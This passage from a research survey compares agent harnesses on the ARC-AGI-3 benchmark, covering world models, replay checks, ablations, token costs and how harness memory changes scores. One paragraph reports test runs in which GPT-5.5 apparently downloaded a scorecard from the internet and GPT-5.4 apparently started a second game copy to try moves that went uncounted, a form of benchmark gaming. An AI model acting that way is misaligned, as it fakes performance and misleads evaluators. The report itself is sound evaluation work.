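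A separate script restarts the level when the player loses and repeatedly prompts Codex to simplify its program. In the invented game, an agent might have written one special case for each grey cell the block had run into. Simplifying would replace these with the rule that grey cells are walls, which also applies to grey cells the block hasn't touched. Rodionov uses this as a practical substitute for minimum description length. The system doesn't measure the program's length, but it prompts Codex to use fewer special cases, and the revised program must still pass replay.

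Zeng and colleagues show why a plan should stop at the first mismatch. In the public game LS20, the player has limited energy and can refuel at yellow stations, each of which works once. An agent that did not stop at mismatches wrote a program that treated the stations as reusable, then committed to a 43-move plan. The first move contradicted the program, because the station disappeared as the player left it. The agent carried out the other 42 moves anyway, returned to where the station had been and ran out of energy. Rodionov's executor would have stopped after one move, although Codex could still bypass it and play directly.

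On the 25 public games, the agent scored 58.12% RHAE with GPT-5.5 and completed 15 games. With GPT-5.4, it scored 41.29% and completed eight. Each figure comes from one run per game, and the runs varied a lot. On FT09, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. On DC22, GPT-5.5 used 1,586 actions without finishing the first level, while GPT-5.4 finished four levels. Of the ten games that GPT-5.5 didn't complete, seven ended early because of technical problems such as service outages or usage limits, and Rodionov counted the score reached by then.

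The test setup needed several corrections before Rodionov could trust these numbers. In an earlier version, GPT-5.5 appears to have worked out which game it was playing and downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the internet. In another run, GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that weren't counted. Rodionov discarded the results from these versions, cut off general internet access and removed every clue to the names of the game and the benchmark. Most of the development used LS20, a public game, so the routine may still be tuned to it.

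Rodionov has since tested the parts of the routine separately in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

### Choosing which experiment to run

Rodionov suspects that the agent often fails because it settles on a wrong world model too early and then keeps refining it. Passing replay tests can encourage this, since an agent that repeats familiar moves will rarely see a wrong prediction. OPINE-World tries to prevent early commitment by tracking what the agent doesn't yet understand.

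OPINE-World uses separate agents for acting and for writing the world model. The acting agent plays the game and keeps notes in English, which can include half-formed ideas such as "this colour may matter". A synthesis agent turns the notes and the record into Python, and rewrites the program when replay shows a mismatch. Once the program passes replay, the acting agent can use it to plan a route to the goal or to a situation it has chosen to test.

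The system also counts what happens to each type of object. It groups the observations by object type, action and context, such as which objects are nearby. For a group $j$ with $n_j$ observations, let $C(j,e)$ be the number of times that effect $e$ occurred, and let $m$ be the number of different effects seen in the game. The estimated probability of each effect is

$$\hat{q}_j(e) = \frac{\alpha_0 + C(j,e)}{m\,\alpha_0 + n_j}$$

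The constant $\alpha_0$ leaves some probability for effects that haven't occurred yet. The uncertainty of the group is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\eta_j = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_e \hat{q}_j(e)\,\log \hat{q}_j(e)$$

It is close to 0 if the same thing nearly always happens and 1 if every effect is equally likely. The average over all groups, weighted by their number of observations, is the ontology error:

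$$\eta = \frac{\sum_j n_j\,\eta_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

An ontology is the set of object types and properties that a description uses. ARC-AGI-3 games have no randomness, so if one action has different effects on the same type of object, the ontology is missing a distinction.

Suppose the agent in the invented game has pressed key 4 ten times, and the block moved six times and stayed put four times. With two possible effects and $\alpha_0 = 1$, the estimated probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12, and the uncertainty is 0.98. The synthesis agent can propose a new feature, in this case whether there is a wall to the right of the block. The feature splits the presses into six that moved the block and four that didn't. The uncertainties of the two groups are 0.54 and 0.65, and their weighted average is 0.59. The system recalculates the uncertainty itself and keeps the feature only if the uncertainty falls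 far enough and at least one of the new groups is large and consistent.

The remaining uncertainty comes from having few observations. With 60 moves and 40 collisions, uncertainty would fall to 0.14 after the split but stay at 0.97 without it. More observations therefore reduce uncertainty only once the program makes the right distinction.

To guide exploration, the system gives each new group a simpler score. If $s$ of its $n$ observations show the most common effect, the score is

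$$1 - \frac{s}{n+1}$$

The six open moves score 1/7 and the four collisions score 1/5, so the acting agent has little reason to repeat either. A group with mixed results keeps a high score, and the system lists situations without any observations as untested. This guidance can waste actions, because an uncertain situation may be irrelevant to the goal. A high ontology error also doesn't identify what is wrong with the program. The program may be missing a wall or a hidden counter, or it may treat two kinds of object as one.

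In the December 2026 version of the paper, OPINE-World scores 84.3% on the public games with GPT-5.5 and completes 21 of them. With Claude Opus 4.8, it scores 78.4% and completes 20. Rodionov's agent also used GPT-5.5, at the same reasoning effort. Rodionov reports a score of 58.12% for it, while Courtis and colleagues list 63.7%. OPINE-World with GPT-5.5 scores at least 20 points higher than both figures.

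The effect counts seem to account for much of this. Without them, the Opus 4.8 version scored 58.2% and completed 12 games. Courtis and colleagues examined nine games where the two versions finished different numbers of levels. The full system observed 920 different effects and the reduced one 449, but both wrote programs that covered nearly all the effects they had seen. The reduced system also repeated the same sequences of actions more often. Its main weakness was therefore gathering evidence. Random exploration did not fix this, and often disrupted plans the agent already knew enough to carry out.

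The English notes helped too. In a smaller test on five games, a version without them needed more actions and more rounds of programming per level. Its failures often involved behaviour that it had tested only a few times and that had several plausible explanations. The agent has to commit to one explanation when it writes the Python, but it can keep the others in its notes.

DreamTeam, an earlier system from 2026, divides the work further, with separate agents for observation, the rules of movement, strategy, experiments, criticism and the final decision. It averaged 38.4% over two runs of the public games, compared with 36% for the previous best comparable system. The larger improvement was in actions per game, which fell by 31%, from 643 to 444. DreamTeam scored far below OPINE-World, but the systems differ in much more than the number of agents.

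### Finding the objects as well as the rules

Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced their harness, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026). They divide the problem into state grounding, which means deciding which objects, properties and relations the program should track, and mechanism discovery, which means finding out how actions change them. Their earlier system VIGA, which rebuilds pictures as 3D scenes, dealt mainly with state grounding.

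The public game CN04 shows how much depends on state grounding. The player moves and rotates pieces so that their connectors meet without the pieces overlapping, and one piece grows. Schema's program stored each piece's body and connectors as separate sets of cells, so it could search the possible rotations and positions to find an arrangement that paired all 14 connectors without overlap. It finished the level in 279 actions. A version that described the game in English kept reconsidering how connectors work and took 1,219 actions.

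LS20 provides a small example of mechanism discovery. The player carries a key-shaped symbol, which the program predicted would stay orange after a certain move, but it turned blue. In a replay of all 139 moves, the program got only this one wrong. The agent added a rule for the object that changes the colour, and the new program reproduced every move. A breadth-first search inside the new program then found a 15-step solution to the level after examining 795 different states.

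Like Rodionov's system, Schema has tools for replay, search and checked execution, but the language model, not a script, decides when to use them. It also chooses what to investigate, which search method to use, and whether to try to reach the goal or a situation that would test a rule.

In July, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores depend on a rule for rerunning games. Claude Opus 4.8 played each game first. If it scored below 80, the stronger Claude Fable 5 played the game again, and the better score counted. The same rule applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, using two levels of reasoning effort instead of two models. Lehmann and colleagues object that a second attempt can raise a game's score but never lower it, so these numbers aren't comparable with those of systems that played each game once.

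In September, Zeng and colleagues published results with one model playing all the games:

| Language model | Ordinary coding harness | Schema | Games completed with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |

These results largely answer the objection. Applying the July rule to September's per-game scores would give the two Claude models 96.8%, less than Fable 5 scored by itself. The rule raised the score mainly by bringing in a stronger model, and a near-perfect score doesn't require the rule.

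The coding harnesses in the table also let the models write code and keep notes, so the gain of 34 to 41 points comes from the way Schema organises the work. Zeng and colleagues tested this further on the ten games that took people the most actions. With Opus 4.8, the full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with English, or removing replay, planning or the check during execution, lowered the score to between 52.4% and 62.3%. Removing the execution check lowered it the most.

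According to Zeng and colleagues, the training data of these models ended before ARC Prize released the benchmark. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised most of the games, although LS20 closely resembles a game from the 2025 preview. But the games are public, so Schema's builders could have tuned the harness to them.

### The same method in other games

Results on other benchmarks make it less likely that Schema works only on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. DiG-bench is a collection of text games with hidden rules and few lives. In one of them, the player has to find out which strings of the letters a, b, c and d the game accepts. Practice questions are free, but each mistake in the quiz that follows costs a life. On one level, Schema with GPT-6 Astra found the rule in twelve questions:

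| Rule in the program | Next questions | What they showed |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | a: accepted | Suggests a rule about the letter a |
| The string ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba: rejected | "ba" ends in a, so the rule is wrong |
| The string starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac: accepted | "ac" doesn't end in a, so this rule is wrong too |
| There are more a's than b's | baa: accepted; abba: rejected; cad: accepted | All three fit |

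It then answered all eight quiz questions correctly. The last three practice questions were well chosen, because they changed the order and number of the letters in ways that earlier rules would have got wrong. At medium reasoning effort, Schema won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games over three runs, compared with 8.7 for the same model in a basic harness. At maximum effort the averages were 20.3 and 18.0, so the harness added less when the model did more reasoning by itself.

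MazeBench, which has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect, tests whether an agent can keep its knowledge over a long game. After about 2,600 actions, Schema discovered that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends, and it wrote this rule into its program. Almost 25,000 actions later, it reached a different ice maze. In between, the harness had shortened the model's conversation at least 35 times to fit the context window. The agent only had to add the new room's layout, without changing the movement rules. A search then found a 38-action route to the gem, and every action worked as predicted.

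In 36 hours, Schema collected 33 gems. The median among the 50 best human players was 29, although the top players found 80. After 20,673 actions, Schema had 30 gems and the same model in Codex had 23. These counts come from one run of each system, so the difference could partly be chance.

### Deciding when to build a model

A world model takes time and computation to write, and some games are simple enough to play without one. Tycho, the system by Lehmann and colleagues, therefore makes the world model optional. In July 2026, they compared four arrangements on the public games, using Claude Opus 4.8 and one run of each:

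| Arrangement | RHAE | Levels completed (of 183) |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 79.07% | 157 |
| The playing agent writes one if it wants to | 85.36% | 162 |
| The playing agent can ask a second agent to build one | 88.49% | 166 |
| The second agent repairs the model automatically after every failed check | 83.07% | 162 |

An agent without a world-model program did well because it had the complete record of the game and could analyse it with code. Letting the agent ask for a world model added 9.42 points, and this gain didn't depend on any single game. The differences among the three arrangements with a world model are less certain, since each did better than the others on some games. With the best arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both reached 100%. Opus 5 finished all the levels in 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the human baseline.

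Automatic repair produced programs that predicted the game much more accurately than those built on request, but the agent completed fewer levels with automatic repair. Lehmann and colleagues explain that an accurate simulation of movement doesn't identify the goal, and that consulting it doesn't always improve the next action. The repairs also used some of the 3,500 language model calls that Tycho allowed per game, and five of the games reached that limit before the agent had finished them.

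## What each part contributes: a controlled comparison

Schema, OPINE-World and Rodionov's agent all have a language model write an executable world model and replay recorded moves through it. But they differ in their prompts, notes and ways of exploring, and often in their language models. Any of these differences could explain why one system scores higher than another.

The same agent's score can vary with the test conditions. Rodionov's first agent scored around 60% in two runs with GPT-5.5, but Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, measured 45.1% under a limit of 500 actions per game. Their own agent scored 41.2% under the same limit. It uses code to search a complete log of the game, and its prompt doesn't ask for a world model. The four-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of a world model, because Rodionov's agent also has a prompt about twenty times as long, two helper agents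 and images of the screen.

An ablation is a fairer test. Researchers remove or change one part of a system, keep the rest, and see how the score moves.

### Four versions of one agent

In July 2026, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simplified agent. In all of them, Codex plays the game and a small control program prompts it, as in the first agent. Each version adds something to the one before:

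| Version | What Codex must write | Prompts to simplify | Replay programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | A description of the game in words | No | No |
| Executable | The description, plus a world model and planner in any form it likes | No | No |
| Simplification | Same as the executable version | Yes | No |
| Verification | The description, plus a world model and planner with fixed interfaces | Yes | Yes |

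All four versions can write and run Python. The textual version can use a quick script to search for a route, for example, but it doesn't have to maintain a program that simulates the game. It is still instructed to build a world model in words, plan with it, and log its hypotheses and the evidence for them. The study therefore compares several ways of proposing and checking explanations, with no version that plays without being instructed to do so.

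In the simplification version, the control program prompts Codex to improve its model each time Codex hands back control. Early in a game it sends one light prompt. Later it sends four in a row, three to simplify the rules more and more broadly and one to tidy the planner.

The verification version gets replay programs and templates like those of the first agent. The templates fix the interfaces between the parts of the model. The prompt tells Codex to run the replay after every change to the model, but nothing forces it to. No prompt mentions the program that stops a plan at the first wrong prediction, so the study doesn't test the check whose removal hurt Schema most.

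Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at high and extra-high reasoning effort. Each of the 16 combinations played the 25 public games once, for 400 games in all. Codex started every game with a clean workspace, and a game ended if Codex used 1,500 actions on one level. If a technical failure ruined a game, Rodionov discarded and reran the whole set of 25, because long, difficult games are more likely to hit one and replacing only the failed games would have raised the scores.

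### What the scores show

The table gives the mean RHAE over the 25 games:

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 34.36 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 48.05 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 58.50 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 72.52 |

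Requiring an executable world model changed the score by −0.62, +4.05, −7.69 and −2.81 points, in the order of the table's rows. It raised the score in only one setting and lowered it at both effort levels with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suggests that writing a simulator took effort away from playing the game.

Adding the simplification prompts lowered the score by 2.94 points in the weakest setting and raised it by 3.39 to 8.38 points in the other three. A weak agent may not yet have a sound model, and repeated rewriting can damage a model that is only partly right. With GPT-5.5, however, the prompts only recovered the points lost to the executable requirement, so the simplification version scored about the same as the textual one.

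The verification version came first in all four settings. Its lead over the simplification version was 8.56, 0.62, 7.29 and 1.69 points.

The choice of model and effort mattered more. Averaged over the four versions, extra-high effort added about 14 points for either model, and moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about 24. Each change improved every version.

The verification version also used between 1.82 and 3.26 times as many weighted tokens as the textual version. Rodionov counted an ordinary input token as a sixth of an output token and an input token reused from the cache as a sixtieth.

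Extra reasoning effort was a better use of tokens than verification. With GPT-5.5, the textual version at extra-high effort scored 72.51 using 68 million of these tokens, while the verification version at high effort scored 65.64 using 205 million. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, but the textual version led by only 1.5 points.

### How much could be chance

Because each game was run only once, a single bad game can decide a comparison. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification version scored 4.76 on the game R11L and left five of its six levels unfinished. In the other three settings, it scored between 47.62 and 100 on that game. Rodionov attributes the failure to tunnel vision, in which the agent fixes on a wrong idea and stops looking for others. If the verification version had scored 100, as the simplification version did, its average would have risen by 3.8 points, more than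 twice the simplification version's lead.

Good luck could have inflated the verification version's 8.56-point lead with GPT-5.4 at high effort. Almost all of the lead comes from three games, AR25, M0R0 and TR87. On the other 22 games, the verification version was ahead by about half a point on average.

The per-game scores also allow an estimate of the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to shift an average. The standard error of the verification version's lead over the simplification version is between 5 and 7 points in each of the four settings. None of the leads is as large as two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance.

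The consistency of the ranking is better evidence than the lead in any one comparison. If the simplification and verification versions were equally good, the verification version would win all four comparisons by chance one time in 16. So verification probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

It is also unclear which part of the verification version helps. It adds fixed interfaces, templates and replay programs to the simplification version, and it must reproduce the screen exactly. The interfaces alone might help, because Codex doesn't have to design them. Rodionov also didn't test verification without simplification. That combination might have done better in the weakest setting, where the simplification prompts seemed to do harm.

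### The follow-up with a stronger model

Rodionov changed the agent because of the R11L failure and a similar one in a discarded set of runs, where the verification version used 1,008 actions on the first level of SK48, which takes people 61. In the new version, if the agent has lost and used many actions on a level, the control program prompts it to look for overlooked evidence, form a new hypothesis and try a different plan.

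With this prompt and a faster game program, the verification version's score with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort rose from 74.78 to 82.01. This gain is larger than most of the differences between versions in the main study. But one game, R11L, accounts for 3.1 of the 7.2 points, and its score might have improved on a second try even without these changes.

Rodionov then compared the textual and verification versions using OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Both versions had the new prompt, and each again played every game once:

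| Effort | Version | RHAE | Levels unfinished | Actions | Cost (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-high | Textual | 92.34 | 5 | not reported | 32.32 |
| Extra-high | Verification | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| Maximum | Textual | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Maximum | Verification | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

At maximum effort, the textual version finished all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov therefore answers no to the question in the study's title, at least for this model at maximum effort on the public games. In that setting, an agent can play efficiently without maintaining a program, simplifying it on request or running exact replays.

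Verification still helped somewhat. The version with verification finished every level at the lower effort setting, and at maximum effort it used 23% fewer actions than the textual version. But it cost roughly three times as much, so it is worthwhile only if saving actions matters more than saving computation. Its lead in RHAE again came mostly from a few games. At extra-high effort, BP35 and LF52 account for 5.4 of the 6.6 points.

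Previous exposure to the games could also have affected the result. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after ARC Prize had published the games. Its training data ended before most of them appeared, but Rodionov can't rule out that the model had seen them and could recognise a game from its screen. This especially matters for the textual version, because an agent that already knows the rules has little need to work them out in a program.

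### What the textual version already includes

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect with the same model. Its system, also called Twin, blocks every scored action until the agent's program reproduces all the recorded moves. The system scored 93.3 and finished 23 games, while Codex without any of Twin's software scored 61.1 and finished 13. This comparison removes the world model, replay, guided exploration, planning and the check during play all at once, so it can't separate their effects.

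GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well in Zeng and colleagues' ordinary coding harness. Rodionov's textual version, which doesn't have to maintain a program, scored more than 30 points higher than either and close to Twin. Much of the benefit may therefore come from instructions to keep a written model and record the evidence, together with prompts after each failure. This needs a direct test because the systems differ in other ways, including their limits on play.

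Skoutnev and colleagues suggest that blocking unchecked actions may explain why Twin finished BP35, LF52 and SK48 when none of the systems they compared it with did. Rodionov's verification version also finished all three with GPT-5.6 Sol, although nothing forced it to run its checks. The textual version finished all three at maximum effort.

Skoutnev and colleagues also tested Twin's final programs, which had passed replay, on actions the agent had never tried in the states it had visited. The programs predicted the whole next screen correctly in 70.1% of cases, with rates from 9.9% to 98.8% across games. They had clearly learned rules that applied beyond the recorded moves, but replay had left many errors undetected.

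### Do other ablations agree?

Zeng and colleagues' test of Schema, by contrast, supports using executable models, since Schema did worse with English in place of its program. That test used harder games, which may explain part of the difference. Schema also uses its program for replay and search, so an English version probably loses those tools, whereas Rodionov's textual version could still write scripts.

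In the July comparison by Lehmann and colleagues, all three arrangements with a program also outscored the agent without one. To test how much these gains depend on the choice of games, the researchers recalculated them for random samples of the 25 games. For the best arrangement, in which the playing agent asks a second agent to build the model, the 95% interval for the gain is 4.0 to 15.8 points. The intervals for the other two include zero. None of the intervals account for chance variation between runs, because Lehmann and colleagues also ran each arrangement only once.

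Agents played better with models built on request than with automatically repaired ones, although the models built on request correctly predicted only 16.2% of the moves on which they could be scored, compared with 88.1% for the repaired models. The benefit also can't have come mainly from following the planner's routes, because only about 0.2% of the actions recorded with models built on request matched a planned route. The logs are incomplete and exclude search code the agents wrote themselves, but the low match rate suggests that the second agent helped in some other way, perhaps by analysing the evidence afresh.

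In SK48, the agent that had models built on request misunderstood the goal, even though its program reproduced the observed moves. It called the second agent 13 times, took 314 actions and finished no levels.

Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in November with four newer models and three runs of each arrangement. By then every arrangement averaged at least 98.68, so only actions and cost could separate them. The table gives averages for one run of all 25 games:

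| Model | Actions without a world model | Cost | Actions with automatic repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 | $26 | 6,516 | $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 | $49 | 6,277 | $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 | $142 | 7,050 | $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 | $164 | 6,791 | $449 |

Automatic repair saved actions with every model, but it cost about three to seven times as much. The two GPT models got a similar saving from models built on request, at about half the cost of automatic repair. The Claude models almost never used the model-building tools unless the harness did it for them. This agrees with Rodionov's follow-up, in which the program saved actions but the agent could finish the games without those savings.

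The OPINE-World study can't show whether a program or replay is necessary, because Courtis and colleagues kept both in every version. Removing the counts that guide exploration caused its 20-point drop, which is larger than any difference between Rodionov's versions in one setting. What an agent chooses to try may therefore matter more than how it writes down the results.

Courtis and colleagues tested how the program's organisation affects its accuracy. They gave every version the same record of 757 actions from the game G50T and turned off exploration so that none could gather more evidence. They measured how well the finished programs predicted moves from random play. The full system got 83.9% right on average over five runs. The figure was 73.2% when all the rules had to be in one large function, and 64.4% when each type of object had to have its own function. Results varied a lot between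 runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

The versions differed most clearly when the researchers changed one rule, the direction in which doors slide. The full system repaired its program by changing about five lines on average. The version with one large function changed 314 lines, and the version with separate object types changed 230. These results come from a single game, but they suggest that requiring an agent to write a program can help or hurt, depending on how the agent organises the program.

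### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would change only the part under test and keep the same language model, effort, control program and limits on play. It would need at least six versions. Four would maintain a program, with and without simplification prompts and with and without replay. Two would use only text, with and without simplification prompts, because exact replay requires something a computer can run. Rodionov has run four of the six and names the other two as future work. All the versions with a program should have the same interface, so that the effect of the interface isn't confused with the effect of replay.

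Each version should also get the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a version with more checks may perform better because it reasons more. The textual version could use its tokens for a longer analysis before each move, or to recheck its evidence.

The experiment would also need repeated runs. If most of the variation in Rodionov's scores comes from luck in individual runs, playing each game nine times would reduce a standard error of 7 points to about 2.4. That would be enough to detect a difference of around 5 points, but not one of 1 or 2.

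The games should be new to the models and hard enough that the textual version doesn't already finish them all, because the strongest models now have almost no room to improve on the public set. Researchers should also record what each agent does, because an agent told to use only text may write a simulator anyway, and one told to run replay may skip it. Giving every version the same recorded moves, as Courtis and colleagues did, would show whether a part helps the agent explain its evidence or collect better evidence.

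## What strong models do without a prescribed loop

Schema, OPINE-World and even Rodionov's textual version tell the model how to investigate a game. ARC Prize's official runs give the model the screens and the available actions, but no method for investigating the game. In spring 2026, leading models failed almost completely under these conditions. By December, one of them had scored 100% on hidden games, though only in a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves.

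### How two models failed in spring 2026

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private games. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

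Models most often failed by learning what an action did but not how to use it. In the game CD82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By step 4, Opus had identified the action that turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another apply paint. It never combined the two, and it scored 0%. Opus had proposed correct rules but hadn't used them to predict what turning and then dipping would produce. If it had made that prediction and compared it with the target in the corner, it could have found both the goal and a plan.

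Other runs went wrong at the proposing step. The models repeatedly mistook new games for well-known ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In LS20, the player has to transform a key-shaped symbol, but GPT-5.5 mistook the game for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. The models also used these analogies to choose their actions, so they used many moves to test ideas from the wrong game. A poor first guess would have done little harm if the next few actions had ruled it out.

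The third pattern is a failure to check a rule. In KA59, Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character, but its clicks still worked on the first level, which it finished in 37 actions. The second level requires matching shapes and pushing. Opus turned its mistake into the rule "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. A model can finish a level by luck with a wrong rule, just as a wrong rule can pass a single hidden test in a grid puzzle.

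ARC Prize attributes "wrong compression" to Opus and "failure to compress" to GPT-5.5. Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but didn't choose among them. In AR25, it identified the mirror effect, then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. In Bayesian terms, Opus gave one hypothesis too much probability too early, while GPT-5.5 kept its probability spread out after the evidence had narrowed the options.

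This contrast may partly reflect how ARC Prize collected the traces. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal tests, so ARC Prize reran it in a mode designed to elicit more explicit descriptions of its interpretation of events. That mode may have led it to list more possibilities.

### What a model loses with its earlier reasoning

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the confusion of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. The model had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could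 see at most 42 screens, though a game can take hundreds of actions.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Because it could build on its earlier analysis, it reasoned less before each move.

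In the invented game with the blue block, the agent had concluded after four presses that grey cells are walls and had rejected the idea that key 4 works only once. The official harness would delete both conclusions by discarding the agent's reasoning. The agent could work them out again from the record, but it would have to do so before every move and might get them wrong each time. If it recovered the right rule 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, the probability that it would use the right rule for 20 moves in a row would be only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

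Dropping old screens also removes the evidence. Without the first two presses, the rule "key 4 works only once" fits everything the agent can still see, and nothing shows that grey cells block movement. The agent may therefore return to a hypothesis it has already ruled out.

This may be another reason GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. A model that has to restart its analysis on every move is likely to change its answer often. The same problem may also explain part of the benefit of coding harnesses, since files can preserve rules and evidence even if the agent never runs a simulator.

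OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so it's unclear which mattered more. Better memory wasn't enough for a high score. On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 95% in two setups that let it run code, the Schema harness of Zeng and colleagues and Rodionov's textual version (at maximum effort).

### GPT-6 Astra and the harness gap

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next leading model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much like OpenAI's July setup.

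| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

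Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It's unclear how much hidden reasoning there was to preserve with no reasoning effort, so keeping the conversation itself may account for much of the gain.

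Constantin is also right that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was unfair, because the two scores came from different harnesses. But the title overstates the point. With the standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7%, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. And GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and compacted its history, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's near-perfect score.

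With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. This finding suggests that the main difficulty for these models is finding the rules rather than using them.

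The gap between the harnesses remained in December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% with the adapter, but it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2, which presumably comes from the adapter because, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, all language model results come from one of these two harnesses.

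ARC Prize argues that the standard harness provides all the information a model needs, and that a future general intelligence should manage with it. Using the same harness for every company also makes the scores easier to compare. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its own products use. The adapter is the better test of whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, because with the standard harness a model can find the right rule and still lose it by taking poor notes.

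### Rules in shorthand

ARC Prize also studied the notes that Astra chose to keep. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were unusually precise and compact. It invented a shorthand for each game's objects, controls and plans, as in these examples from the games S5I5 and WA30:

| Game | Astra's note | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S5I5 | `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click for each operation |
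| S5I5 | `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A sequence of changes to the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10 |
| WA30 | `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The player's position on turn 5, what it is carrying and which way it faces |

ARC Prize describes this as algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. The shorthand has no interpreter, so the model itself has to work out what the rules predict.

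That doesn't rule out analysis by synthesis, since the listener in Halle's theory also applies rules internally. Astra's plans imply predictions, because a series of changes to the mechanisms makes sense only if it leads somewhere useful. The game also shows the true result of every action, which is an outside check that an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle doesn't provide. A model could therefore carry out the whole loop without a program.

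The notes don't show that Astra compared rival explanations. It could have recognised a familiar type of puzzle, described it accurately and planned well without doing so. Its low action counts could come from careful checking or from first guesses so good that they needed little checking.

Researchers could learn more by having the model write down, before each action, what it expects to happen. If it is doing analysis by synthesis, a wrong prediction should lead it to change the rule responsible. But asking for predictions might create the behavior that the experiment is meant to detect, so some runs should not ask for them. In those runs, researchers could look for actions that don't advance the goal but help distinguish between two plausible rules.

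They could also replace a correct rule in the notes with a false one. If Astra acts on the false rule, sees that the result is wrong and repairs the rule, it must both use and check its notes. If its play doesn't change, the notes may be only a summary of reasoning that happens elsewhere. Changing one of the game's own rules partway through would test whether the model can revise that rule and keep the rest, which Courtis and colleagues tested with sliding doors.

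These experiments would be easier with the standard harness, where the notes are visible. The highest scores come from runs with the adapter, which are the hardest to explain because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves.

### Models that write their own checks

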